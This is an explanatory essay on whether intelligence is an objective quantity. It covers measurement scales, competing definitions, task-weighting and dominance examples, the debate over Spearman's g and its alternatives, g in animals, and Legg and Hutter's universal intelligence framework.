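# Is Intelligence an Objective Quantity or a Matter of Definition?

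## What would it mean for intelligence to be an objective quantity?

Intelligence is the general mental ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems, as opposed to skill at one trade or game. Psychologists have tried to measure it since 1905, when Alfred Binet in France put together thirty short tasks for children, and many of today's IQ tests descend from his. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later extended the word to machines. They speak of systems below, at and above "human level", and of a possible superintelligence far above it.

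If intelligence is an objective quantity, a mouse has a little of it, a chimpanzee has more, a person has more still, and a future machine might have more than any of them, much as one stone can be heavier than another. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a quantity exists. On the opposing view, "intelligent" works more like "healthy" or "athletic". Several precise definitions fit the everyday word about equally well but rank minds differently. If that is right, some questions about which of two minds is more intelligent have no answer until someone picks a definition.

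### Four claims

"Intelligence is an objective quantity" packs at least four claims into one sentence:

1. The word "intelligence" picks out one property, and not a bundle of unrelated ones under a shared name.
2. The property puts systems in order: of any two, either one has more of it or they have the same amount.
3. Differences in the property have a size, so it makes sense to ask how far ahead one system is.
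4. The ordering does not depend on anyone's interests, such as which tasks people happen to care about or pay for.

Some of these can hold without the others, except that differences can hardly have a size where there is no order. "Jade" names two different minerals, so the word doesn't pick out a single one, though each is as objective as anything in geology. Market price is a single property that puts goods in order, with differences of exact size, yet it depends entirely on what people want. Logical strength doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it doesn't put all theories in order. One theory is logically stronger than another if it entails everything the other entails and something more. In many pairs of theories, neither entails the other, so neither is stronger and they are not equal either.

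"Objective" has a fairly settled sense in the philosophy of measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science*, realists about a quantity hold that its values do not depend on the beliefs, conventions or methods of the people who measure it. This definition does not exclude properties of minds, so intelligence can be psychological and still be objective.

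### Order, intervals and ratios

How much a number means depends on its scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes one can make to all the numbers without invalidating the scale.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). The difference in hardness between 9 and 10 need not match the difference between 1 and 2, and any other ten increasing numbers would give the same information.

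On an interval scale, the size of differences is also meaningful. In Celsius, for example, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. Ratios are still not meaningful, because the zero point is set by convention. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples have meaning. Length and mass have ratio scales, and so does temperature in kelvins. Those two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvins, so the hotter one is about 10 per cent hotter.

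Stevens classed scales of intelligence as ordinal, like the hardness of minerals, though he allowed that they are meant to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to say what zero intelligence would be. The history of IQ supports his view. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, recounts that testers at first divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. That looks like a ratio scale, but psychologists gave up on mental age. A modern IQ score is only a person's position within a population, on a bell curve with its middle at 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 140 is therefore not twice an IQ of 70. Anyone who calls a machine ten times as intelligent as a person is assuming a ratio scale, which IQ tests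 do not provide.

### What people have meant by the word

Legg and Hutter collected nearly twenty definitions of intelligence from psychology. In one, H. Woodrow calls it "the capacity to acquire capacity". In another, from 1923, Edwin Boring writes, "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Legg and Hutter's own definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

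These definitions can rank a quick six-year-old and a slow adult differently. By Woodrow's definition, the child may well be more intelligent, since the child learns faster. By Legg and Hutter's wording, the adult seems more intelligent, because the adult can manage more things in more places, unless the child is given years to catch up. Legg and Hutter discuss the case of the child and conclude that the disagreement is about time scale. By Boring's definition, the answer depends on whether the tester uses raw scores, on which the adult probably does better, or scores relative to others of the same age, on which the child probably does.

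Boring's definition also awkwardly implies that language models are more intelligent than the average human, since they already score above the human average on IQ tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note these scores in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, but think they plainly do not establish that the models have human-level general intelligence. In their view, such tests at most correlate with a wider set of abilities in humans.

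Legg and Hutter see more agreement among the definitions than their variety suggests. Nearly all involve an individual, its surroundings, and its success at achieving a goal, and they turned these common elements into a formula, the Legg-Hutter score. The phrase "a wide range of environments" still leaves open which environments count and how much, and they describe weighting different areas of performance as a fundamental problem.

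Other definitions cover only minds more intelligent than ours. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that does far better than humans at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat his wording as the formal definition.

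An earlier version of the definition, in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), excludes companies and the scientific community, although they can do many things that no single person can. Bostrom wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom was therefore comparing performance field by field, as Good had compared it activity by activity, and neither definition needs a total score.

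### Three systems and three tasks

A small invented example shows why that matters. Three AI systems take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 74 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 60 | 66.7 | 64 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 70 | 83.3 | 88 |

B leads A if the three tasks have equal weight, but A leads B if task 1 counts for 0.6 of the total and the others for 0.2 each. A is 30 points ahead on task 1, 40 behind on task 2 and level on task 3, so A leads whenever task 1 has more than one and a third times the weight of task 2. The scores don't show whether task 1 should have that much weight.

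C, however, beats both of the others on every task, so it beats them under any positive weights. One system *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Under the principle philosophers call Strong Pareto, a thing that is better along one dimension and at least as good along all the others is better overall. Hedden and Muñoz defend this principle for comparisons of value in *Dimensions of Value*.

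So a person can deny that intelligence has a single scale and still compare minds. In the example, C ranks above both A and B, but ranking A against B requires a choice of weights.

Dominance also requires weaker assumptions about the scores. A weighted average assumes that points are evenly spaced and that a point on one task is worth a known amount on another. Stevens warned that averages of ordinal scores go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he conceded that psychologists who use them often get fruitful results. Suppose the examiners re-mark task 2 more harshly at the top, so that 80 becomes 60 and 85 becomes 65, while 40 stays the same. The systems keep their order on the task, but B's equal-weight average drops to 60, which puts A ahead of B even though the weights are the same. C still dominates both, and would do so after any re-marking that preserved the order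 on each task.

A single extra task can end dominance. If we add a fourth task on which A beats C, C no longer dominates A. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, the chance that one of two equally matched systems dominates the other would halve with each extra task, from one in four with three tasks to one in 512 with ten. Dominance is much more common when those who score well on one task also tend to score well on others, as people do on mental tests. This pattern is the basis for the "general factor" in psychology.

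Good's definition amounts to dominance over every human being by a wide margin. Bostrom's is looser because "virtually all" permits a few exceptions, and somebody who cared enormously about one of them could still rank a human higher. The phrase "domains of interest" also makes his definition depend explicitly on human interests. Both definitions need some notion of a large margin, at least within each task, and neither ranks the machines that qualify. Bostrom's book distinguishes superintelligences that are fast, ones made up of many cooperating minds, and ones that can do intellectual work no human can do in practice. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, these are good at different kinds of task. Two such machines could therefore each far surpass humanity without either dominating the other, as with A and B.

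### The range of positions

A full realist accepts all four claims, holding that intelligence exists in the world as mass does and that tests estimate it with some error. The argument comes from realism about measurement in general. When different procedures give similar answers, the natural explanation is that they measure the same thing. Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests, when properly used, are widely recognized to all measure approximately the same thing, to give stable results over a person's life, and to predict academic performance. This is decent evidence about people, but it doesn't automatically extend to octopuses or computer programs, for which nobody has established similar results.

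At the other extreme, intelligence is a malleable concept that people shape to their purposes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to this view. They imagine someone sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting them and combining the results into one number. Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. They also think there is no neutral list of tasks. Humans cannot sense electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. Although they reject a single scale, they still accept some comparisons, granting that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure of narrowness.

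Public disputes often conflate the claims. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said there was "no such thing as general intelligence", because human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but brains can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that LeCun defines intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and planning with those predictions, so he may well accept that the word refers to one property. The two men disagreed about how general human intelligence is, and settling that in either's favour would not show that minds fall on one scale.

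Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take one of several positions in between. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they treat "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that nobody yet understands well. Humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, and something about brains accounts for the difference, however intelligence is defined. This view holds that the phenomenon is real without claiming that it has a scale, and it is hard to dispute. But the example is so lopsided that almost any weighting of scientific and technical tasks would put humans ahead, so it doesn't help with A and B.

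A different middle view comes from the philosophy of language. "Healthy" has several dimensions, such as the state of the heart and the state of the joints, and there is often more than one admissible way to combine them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, distinguish two possibilities when these ways disagree about two people. The ordering may have a gap, so that neither person is at least as healthy as the other. Or one of them may be at least as healthy as the other, but it is indeterminate which. They lean towards the second possibility, vagueness, though their theory allows both. If intelligence works the same way, how A and B compare depends on how much the admissible weights can vary. If everyone agrees that task 1 matters between 0.8 and 1.2 times as much as task 2, B is ahead on every admissible weighting, so the comparison is no longer vague.

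Convention and realism can also go together, as the history of temperature suggests. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out that different thermometer fluids expand at different rates, and argued that no fact settles which expands evenly until somebody chooses a standard. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such choices are compatible with realism, because people who choose a measure well end up with a word that refers to something that was already there. Someone who thinks this about intelligence can admit that today's definitions are partly stipulation and still expect one of them to turn out to track a real quantity.

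## Does human intelligence vary along one dimension?

The best evidence that intelligence is a single quantity comes from human test scores. People who do better than average on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better on others, such as rotating shapes in the head. Across a population, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, describe it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology, though they deny that a general intelligence explains it. Hardly anyone disputes the correlations, but psychologists have argued for more than a century about what causes them.

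### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a village school in Berkshire he tested how finely children could tell apart musical pitches, shades of grey and weights. He chose these tasks because they were simple, and he wanted to know whether they had anything to do with cleverness. At a preparatory school he compared boys' examination results in four subjects with their sense of pitch and their musical ability. His main results there come from only 22 boys:

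| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, and they mostly shrink towards the bottom and the right. Classics has the highest correlations with the other subjects, followed by French and then the rest in order. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. He inferred that all these activities draw, in different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His critics came to think that a group of functions was the better guess.

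Spearman also tried to correct for measurement error, which makes observed correlations smaller than the true ones. After this correction, the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination in the village school was about 1, and he concluded that the two coincide completely. One of his calculations gave 1.01, which is impossible for a true correlation and shows how imprecise such corrections are with a few dozen children.

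### How factor analysis produces g

Spearman's method grew into factor analysis, a family of techniques for summarising many correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. In the simplest version, a researcher assumes that each person has some amount of a general factor, *g*, and that their score on a test is *g* multiplied by the test's *loading*, plus a remainder specific to the test. If the remainders are unrelated to *g* and to one another, and all the variables are standardised, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The researcher then looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

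Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on g. Their correlations are then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Researchers start from the correlations and work backwards to the loadings. For test 1, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, the test's loading. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance (the spread of its scores) that g accounts for, so here g accounts for 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the variance in the three tests, or about half on average.

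Three tests are too few to check the model, because three loadings can nearly always fit three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations and only four loadings, so the model can fail. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If there is only one factor, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same product for every split. For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is a good fit for such a small sample (22 boys).

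### One factor or several?

Larger studies soon showed that one factor is not enough to explain the correlations between tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate with each other more strongly than either does with mental rotation, and more strongly than g alone allows. In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed several separate "primary mental abilities" in place of g. His original model treated these abilities as uncorrelated, but as Kovacs and Conway recount, they turned out to correlate with one another, so researchers could extract a general factor from them.

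Many psychologists now use a compromise called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has three levels. Narrow skills are at the bottom, broad abilities are in the middle, and g, the general factor, is at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving new problems), crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned), visual-spatial ability, speed, and retrieval from memory. John Carroll based his 1993 version of the hierarchy on a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets. Raymond Cattell and John Horn's original theory of fluid and crystallised intelligence had no general factor, and a statistician can still leave g out and let the broad abilities correlate. Such a model fits the data at least as well, because the model with g is a restricted version of it. It is also unclear whether g and fluid reasoning are different things. In several of the studies that Kovacs and Conway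 review, the two are statistically identical, and in the rest they correlate at 0.93 or more.

Howard Gardner went further than Thurstone, arguing in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several largely independent intelligences, including linguistic, spatial, musical and bodily ones. He listed seven and later added an eighth, for understanding nature. He relied less on test scores than on brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and on prodigies and savants who excel at one thing.

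If Gardner's intelligences were independent, the correlations between them would be close to zero, and most are not. In Spearman's table, a ranking of the boys' musical ability correlates at 0.63 with classics and 0.51 with mathematics, though Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding other people loaded substantially on g. The tests of bodily skill and some of the musical tests had much lower loadings. Gardner objected that such tests measure everything through language and logic. His objection is fair for a written test of social understanding, but less so for Spearman's ranking of musicians. The low loading of bodily skill supports part of Gardner's theory,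 but whether to call a gift for dancing an intelligence or a talent seems to be a choice of words.

Robert Sternberg accepted that conventional tests measure what he called analytical intelligence, but argued that they neglect creative and practical intelligence. The idea is plausible, since some people who excel academically are bad at managing practical affairs. But researchers have struggled to measure practical intelligence well enough to show that it is both broad and separate from g. Linda Gottfredson, a defender of g, argued in a 2003 review that Sternberg's evidence did not show this.

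### How much does g account for?

According to Kovacs and Conway, g usually accounts for 40 or 50 per cent of the variance in a varied set of mental tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 per cent for the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. Human intelligence therefore varies along one large dimension and a number of smaller ones. The large one accounts for more of the variance in groups with lower average ability, and its share has fallen in populations whose IQ scores have risen over the generations.

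Even when tests share a strong general factor, often neither of two people scores higher on all of them. With the correlations in the example (0.56, 0.48 and 0.42) and bell-shaped distributions, one of two randomly chosen people beats the other on all three tests about 49 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if the scores were unrelated. In the other half of cases, each person does better on at least one test, so who ranks higher overall depends on how the tests are weighted. Factor analysis provides weights that summarise the correlations, but someone hiring a translator may reasonably weight the tests differently.

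Two studies suggest that g depends little on which set of tests is used to measure it. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) analysed 42 tests taken by 436 adults from a study of twins who grew up apart. The tests came from three batteries that different psychologists had developed with different ideas about which abilities matter. The g factors extracted from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A replication, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen, with many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The correlations were at least 0.95, except those involving one battery of four similar puzzles, where the lowest was 0.77.

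Boring defined intelligence as what the tests measure. If every battery measured something different, his definition would give as many intelligences as there are batteries. The batteries give consistent results, so g is at least more than an accident of one test's design. But psychologists still decide what counts as a mental test. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not think it was directly relevant to cognitive ability. That was probably sensible, but it depended on a judgement about the meaning of "cognitive" that they could not have derived from the correlations.

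g also predicts success outside the testing room. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined many studies and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades. The figure for job performance is in dispute. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's estimate of 0.51, from 1998, was standard for years. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31, arguing that earlier researchers had corrected too much for the fact that employers see only the people they hire. Either figure is useful to an employer, and neither reveals what g is. A credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, but nobody thinks there is a credit score inside the borrower.

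### The same correlations without a common cause

The simplest explanation of the positive manifold is that people differ in one underlying property that affects performance on every test. Spearman suggested that this property was mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of mental operations, the efficiency of nerve transmission and the size of the brain. All of these may contribute, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. One promising measure, the condition of the brain's white-matter tracts, explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g, according to Kovacs and Conway.

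In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations don't require a single cause. He used dice to simulate a class of 36 boys taking ten tests. For each boy he threw 145 dice, and each test score was the sum of some of them. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 counted towards several, but none counted towards more than five, so nothing was common to all ten tests. Yet the scores passed Spearman's own check for a general factor, in which a certain figure should be close to 1 and here was 1.04.

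Thomson had arranged the overlaps among these dice himself, but in his later "sampling theory" they arise by chance. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small, independent processes that vary equally from person to person. Tests 1, 2 and 3 use random samples of 64, 49 and 36 per cent of them, and a person's score on each test is the sum of the processes it uses. Tests 1 and 2 then share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 10,000 = 3,136 processes. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use, or 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56, which simplifies to the square root of 0.64 × 0.49.

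| Tests | One common cause | Random overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |

The two models give the same three numbers, so the correlations can't show which is true, and more tests would not help. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, a comparison of modern versions, the models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking beyond correlations at the geometry of the scores, though only as an idea to try. The near-perfect agreement between batteries doesn't show which model is true either, because sampling theory also implies that their general factors will agree if every battery draws at random on the same pool of processes.

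Defenders of g have a good reply, which is that the total of each person's 10,000 processes in the example behaves exactly like g. It correlates at 0.8 with test 1, 0.7 with test 2 and 0.6 with test 3, and among people with the same total the tests no longer correlate. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) argues on similar grounds that Thomson merely cut general ability into pieces and then assumed that the pieces existed. It also objects that hard problems require the mind to organise many dependent steps, which a collection of independent processes cannot do. Both points have force. But a total of thousands of unrelated things is not a single cause, just as a country's total wealth is real but doesn't explain why each citizen has money.

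Thomson warned readers in 1916 not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since the mathematics did not settle the question. Critics have also found problems with his theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though a narrow test should presumably draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related but correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes causes very specific losses, whereas we would expect general ones from random overlap.

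In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed another explanation, that mental abilities help one another grow during childhood. Better short-term memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make better use of memory. They compared the mind to a lake. If clean water, many plants and many fish tend to occur together, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would explain the pattern by how these things support each other.

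In this *mutualism* model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. The level depends on a limit of its own, set by resources such as the neural systems behind it, and on the help it gets from other abilities. With *x* for the final level of an ability, *K* for its own limit and *M* for the strength of the help, two abilities settle where

x₁ = K₁ + M x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M x₁.

Suppose the limits K₁ and K₂ vary equally and are unrelated across people, so that a child born with the potential for a good memory is no more likely than others to have the potential for a good vocabulary. If M is 0.3, the adult abilities still correlate at about 0.55, because each has helped the other grow. The model contains no general factor, yet factor analysis would produce one. This can happen even with some competition between abilities, as when a child spends so much time on chess that other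 skills suffer. Van der Maas and colleagues showed with equations and simulations that mutual help could create the positive manifold. It is much harder to show that it does so in real children, and to this extent.

Kovacs and Conway's proposal, *process overlap theory*, is closer to Thomson's, but the overlap between tests is not random. Every test draws on some processes specific to its subject matter, such as storing words or picturing shapes, and on some *executive* processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and shut out distractions. People who are weak in the executive processes therefore score lower on almost every test. But there are several such processes, and different tests need different mixtures of them, so there is no single general ability. Kovacs and Conway borrow the phrase "an executive committee" for this idea.

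Their theory fits some findings that g alone doesn't explain. In reaction-time experiments, a person's slowest responses predict g much better than the fastest ones do, as one would expect if lapses of attention were the cause. g also accounts for more of the variance among people of lower ability, whose scores executive weaknesses would limit more often. But someone who believes in g could accept most of this and say that Kovacs and Conway have found what g consists of. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to give a handful of overlapping processes a single name.

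### A summary or a thing in the head?

Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) made the best-known attack on g. Gould accused Spearman and his successors of *reification*, treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. Factor analysis will produce a general factor from any table of positive correlations, whatever their cause. Gould's example was a set of figures that had all risen over ten years, including his own age, the price of Swiss cheese and the distance between galaxies, which would yield a strong but meaningless general factor. He added that Thurstone had eliminated g by analysing the same kind of data differently.

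g reappears once the analyst lets Thurstone's abilities correlate, as they do, which weakens the last point. The cheese example is also weak, because its figures correlate only because they all rose with time, and nothing similar explains why adults who know more words are better at rotating cubes. Physicists inferred atoms from their effects, so inferring something unobserved is not in itself a mistake. Tredoux says it is unclear what is wrong with reification, and that if it is wrong, Thomson made it worse by assuming many hidden processes where Spearman assumed one general factor.

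But Gould was right that the existence of a general factor doesn't show that there is a general ability. Kovacs and Conway make the same point more carefully. If all the correlations in a table are positive, a researcher can always extract a general factor from them, so the fact that factor analysis produces g doesn't show that g explains the correlations. In a later paper, Kovacs and Conway (2019) call that inference "an illusion of explanation". They recommend treating IQ as an index of several abilities, much as a cost-of-living index combines many prices without causing them to rise.

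Arthur Jensen, one of the leading defenders of g, agreed with part of this. He wrote that g is a factor and not a mental process, because one could discover a process by observing a single person but would have to observe a number of people to discover a factor. He thought that g reflected some property, such as speed, that affects many processes. This claim is more modest than the popular idea of an all-purpose reasoning organ, and it avoids some of the objections to that idea.

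The organ theory has trouble explaining the effects of brain damage. An injury in one place can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, while an injury elsewhere can do the reverse. If people used the same general ability for both kinds of task, losing it should impair both. Defenders of g can answer that such injuries harm only the more specific abilities below g, but then we would expect other injuries to harm g itself, and Kovacs and Conway conclude that there seems to be no place in the brain for g. A property spread throughout the brain, like Jensen's speed, would have no single place to injure.

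On this evidence, g as a statistical summary is about as well established as anything in psychology. It may also correspond to a single cause in the head, but that hasn't been proven, and at least three other explanations fit the main facts. The correlations don't establish the single cause that full realism about intelligence requires.

### Why g is not a scale for all minds

Even if g had a single cause in humans, it would still describe differences among humans. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities and limitations but no g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. Anything that everyone in a population has equally does not affect the correlations between test scores. Nearly every child learns a language without formal lessons, so this ability contributes little to g, though it may be the largest mental difference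 between a person and a chimpanzee.

IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect, but the gains were uneven. Scores rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation on tests of fluid reasoning such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, where people complete patterns of shapes, but by only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. In Johnson and colleagues' data, vocabulary had a higher loading on g than Raven's matrices did (about 0.8 against 0.67). If g had simply gone up, vocabulary scores should have risen at least as much as Raven's scores. Within each generation, people who were good at one test tended to be good at the other, but that pattern was a poor guide to how grandchildren differed from their grandparents, even though they belong to the same species and took similar tests.

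Differences between species could run opposite to differences within each species. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56 within each of two species, but the average member of one species scores two standard deviations higher on test 1 and two lower on test 2 than the average member of the other. Each species has a positive manifold, but in a sample with equal numbers of both, the correlation is about −0.22. The general factor within each species doesn't determine how to weigh one test against the other when comparing the two species, which is the same problem as with systems A and B in the earlier example. The same applies to machines, whose scores have their own general factors.

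Researchers have found some evidence of g in other animals. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five learning tasks and found positive correlations among all of them. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that the first factor explained 38 to 43 per cent of the variance. The mice's scores also correlated with their working memory, as people's do. Most bird species tested gave similar results, but song sparrows had two factors. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* gives a range of 30 to 60 per cent for animals in general, which is close to the human range. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) found recent studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but cautioned that interpreting a statistical g as general intelligence needs further validation.

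The caution is reasonable, because the same percentage can have different causes. Five tasks for mice may all depend on how fast an animal learns to associate things. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* raises the possibility that humans are more likely to work out a rule. In that case, a mouse's g and a person's g would have little in common beyond their name and method of calculation. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait".

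Some researchers compare species directly, testing whether those that do well on one task also do well on others. A positive result would come closer to supporting a universal scale, since it would at least put species in a rough order. But *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, notes that correlations across primate species could be spurious and need not reflect a shared mechanism. A species with nimble hands, for example, might do better on every task that involves opening a box. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, list the ranking of species by cognitive ability among their concerns about the approach.

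## Can intelligence be defined for every possible agent?

Psychologists find g by comparing people with one another, so g can't rank a person against a mouse or a chess program. The alternative is to define intelligence without mentioning any particular species or test. Every agent should then have some amount of it, regardless of what other agents exist. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because a score relative to a population, like IQ, would keep shifting as machines improved.

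Legg and Hutter began by collecting other people's definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists about 70, with 18 from dictionaries and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many mention adapting to new goals and surroundings, which is why breadth matters in Legg and Hutter's own definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It leaves out reasoning, planning and learning, which they treat as means to an end. An agent without these abilities would fail in many environments, but one that succeeded equally well through abilities humans lack would be just as intelligent by this definition.

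### Agents, environments and rewards

To make the definition precise, Legg and Hutter borrowed a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. Its environment is whatever it interacts with. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats.

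The reward takes the place of instructions. An agent with a built-in goal could have only that goal, and explaining a goal in words works only with agents that understand language. Animal trainers have the same problem and solve it with treats. Similarly, an environment can set almost any goal through what it rewards, and the agent only has to collect as much reward as it can.

In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins while a player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses right keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of tosses, and an agent that keeps count will learn to guess two.

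An agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward, *V*, which is the total averaged over everything that could happen by chance. The difficulty is that the ranking of two agents can depend on how long they run. Suppose a hasty agent soon earns 0.9 per cycle, while an explorer averages 0.2 per cycle for 80 cycles and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the hasty agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

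The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, but then somebody has to choose the rate. At 5 per cent per cycle, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and for any such limit there is some task that requires more foresight. Legg and Hutter wanted one definition rather than one for each discount rate, so they admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* then always lies between 0 and 1, and each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards. The choice of time scale remains, as part of the choice of how much each environment should count.

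### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be every computable one, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This allows for chance, since a program that can't predict a coin toss can still calculate the odds. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics are computable in this sense, so the restriction probably excludes little that a real agent would encounter.

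There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, so IQ tests already reward people for using Occam's razor. Agents that use it will also tend to score higher if simple environments count for more.

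Occam's razor sometimes fails. In another example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means doing what is most likely to succeed given the evidence, even when it turns out badly, so a measure of intelligence has to average over many environments.

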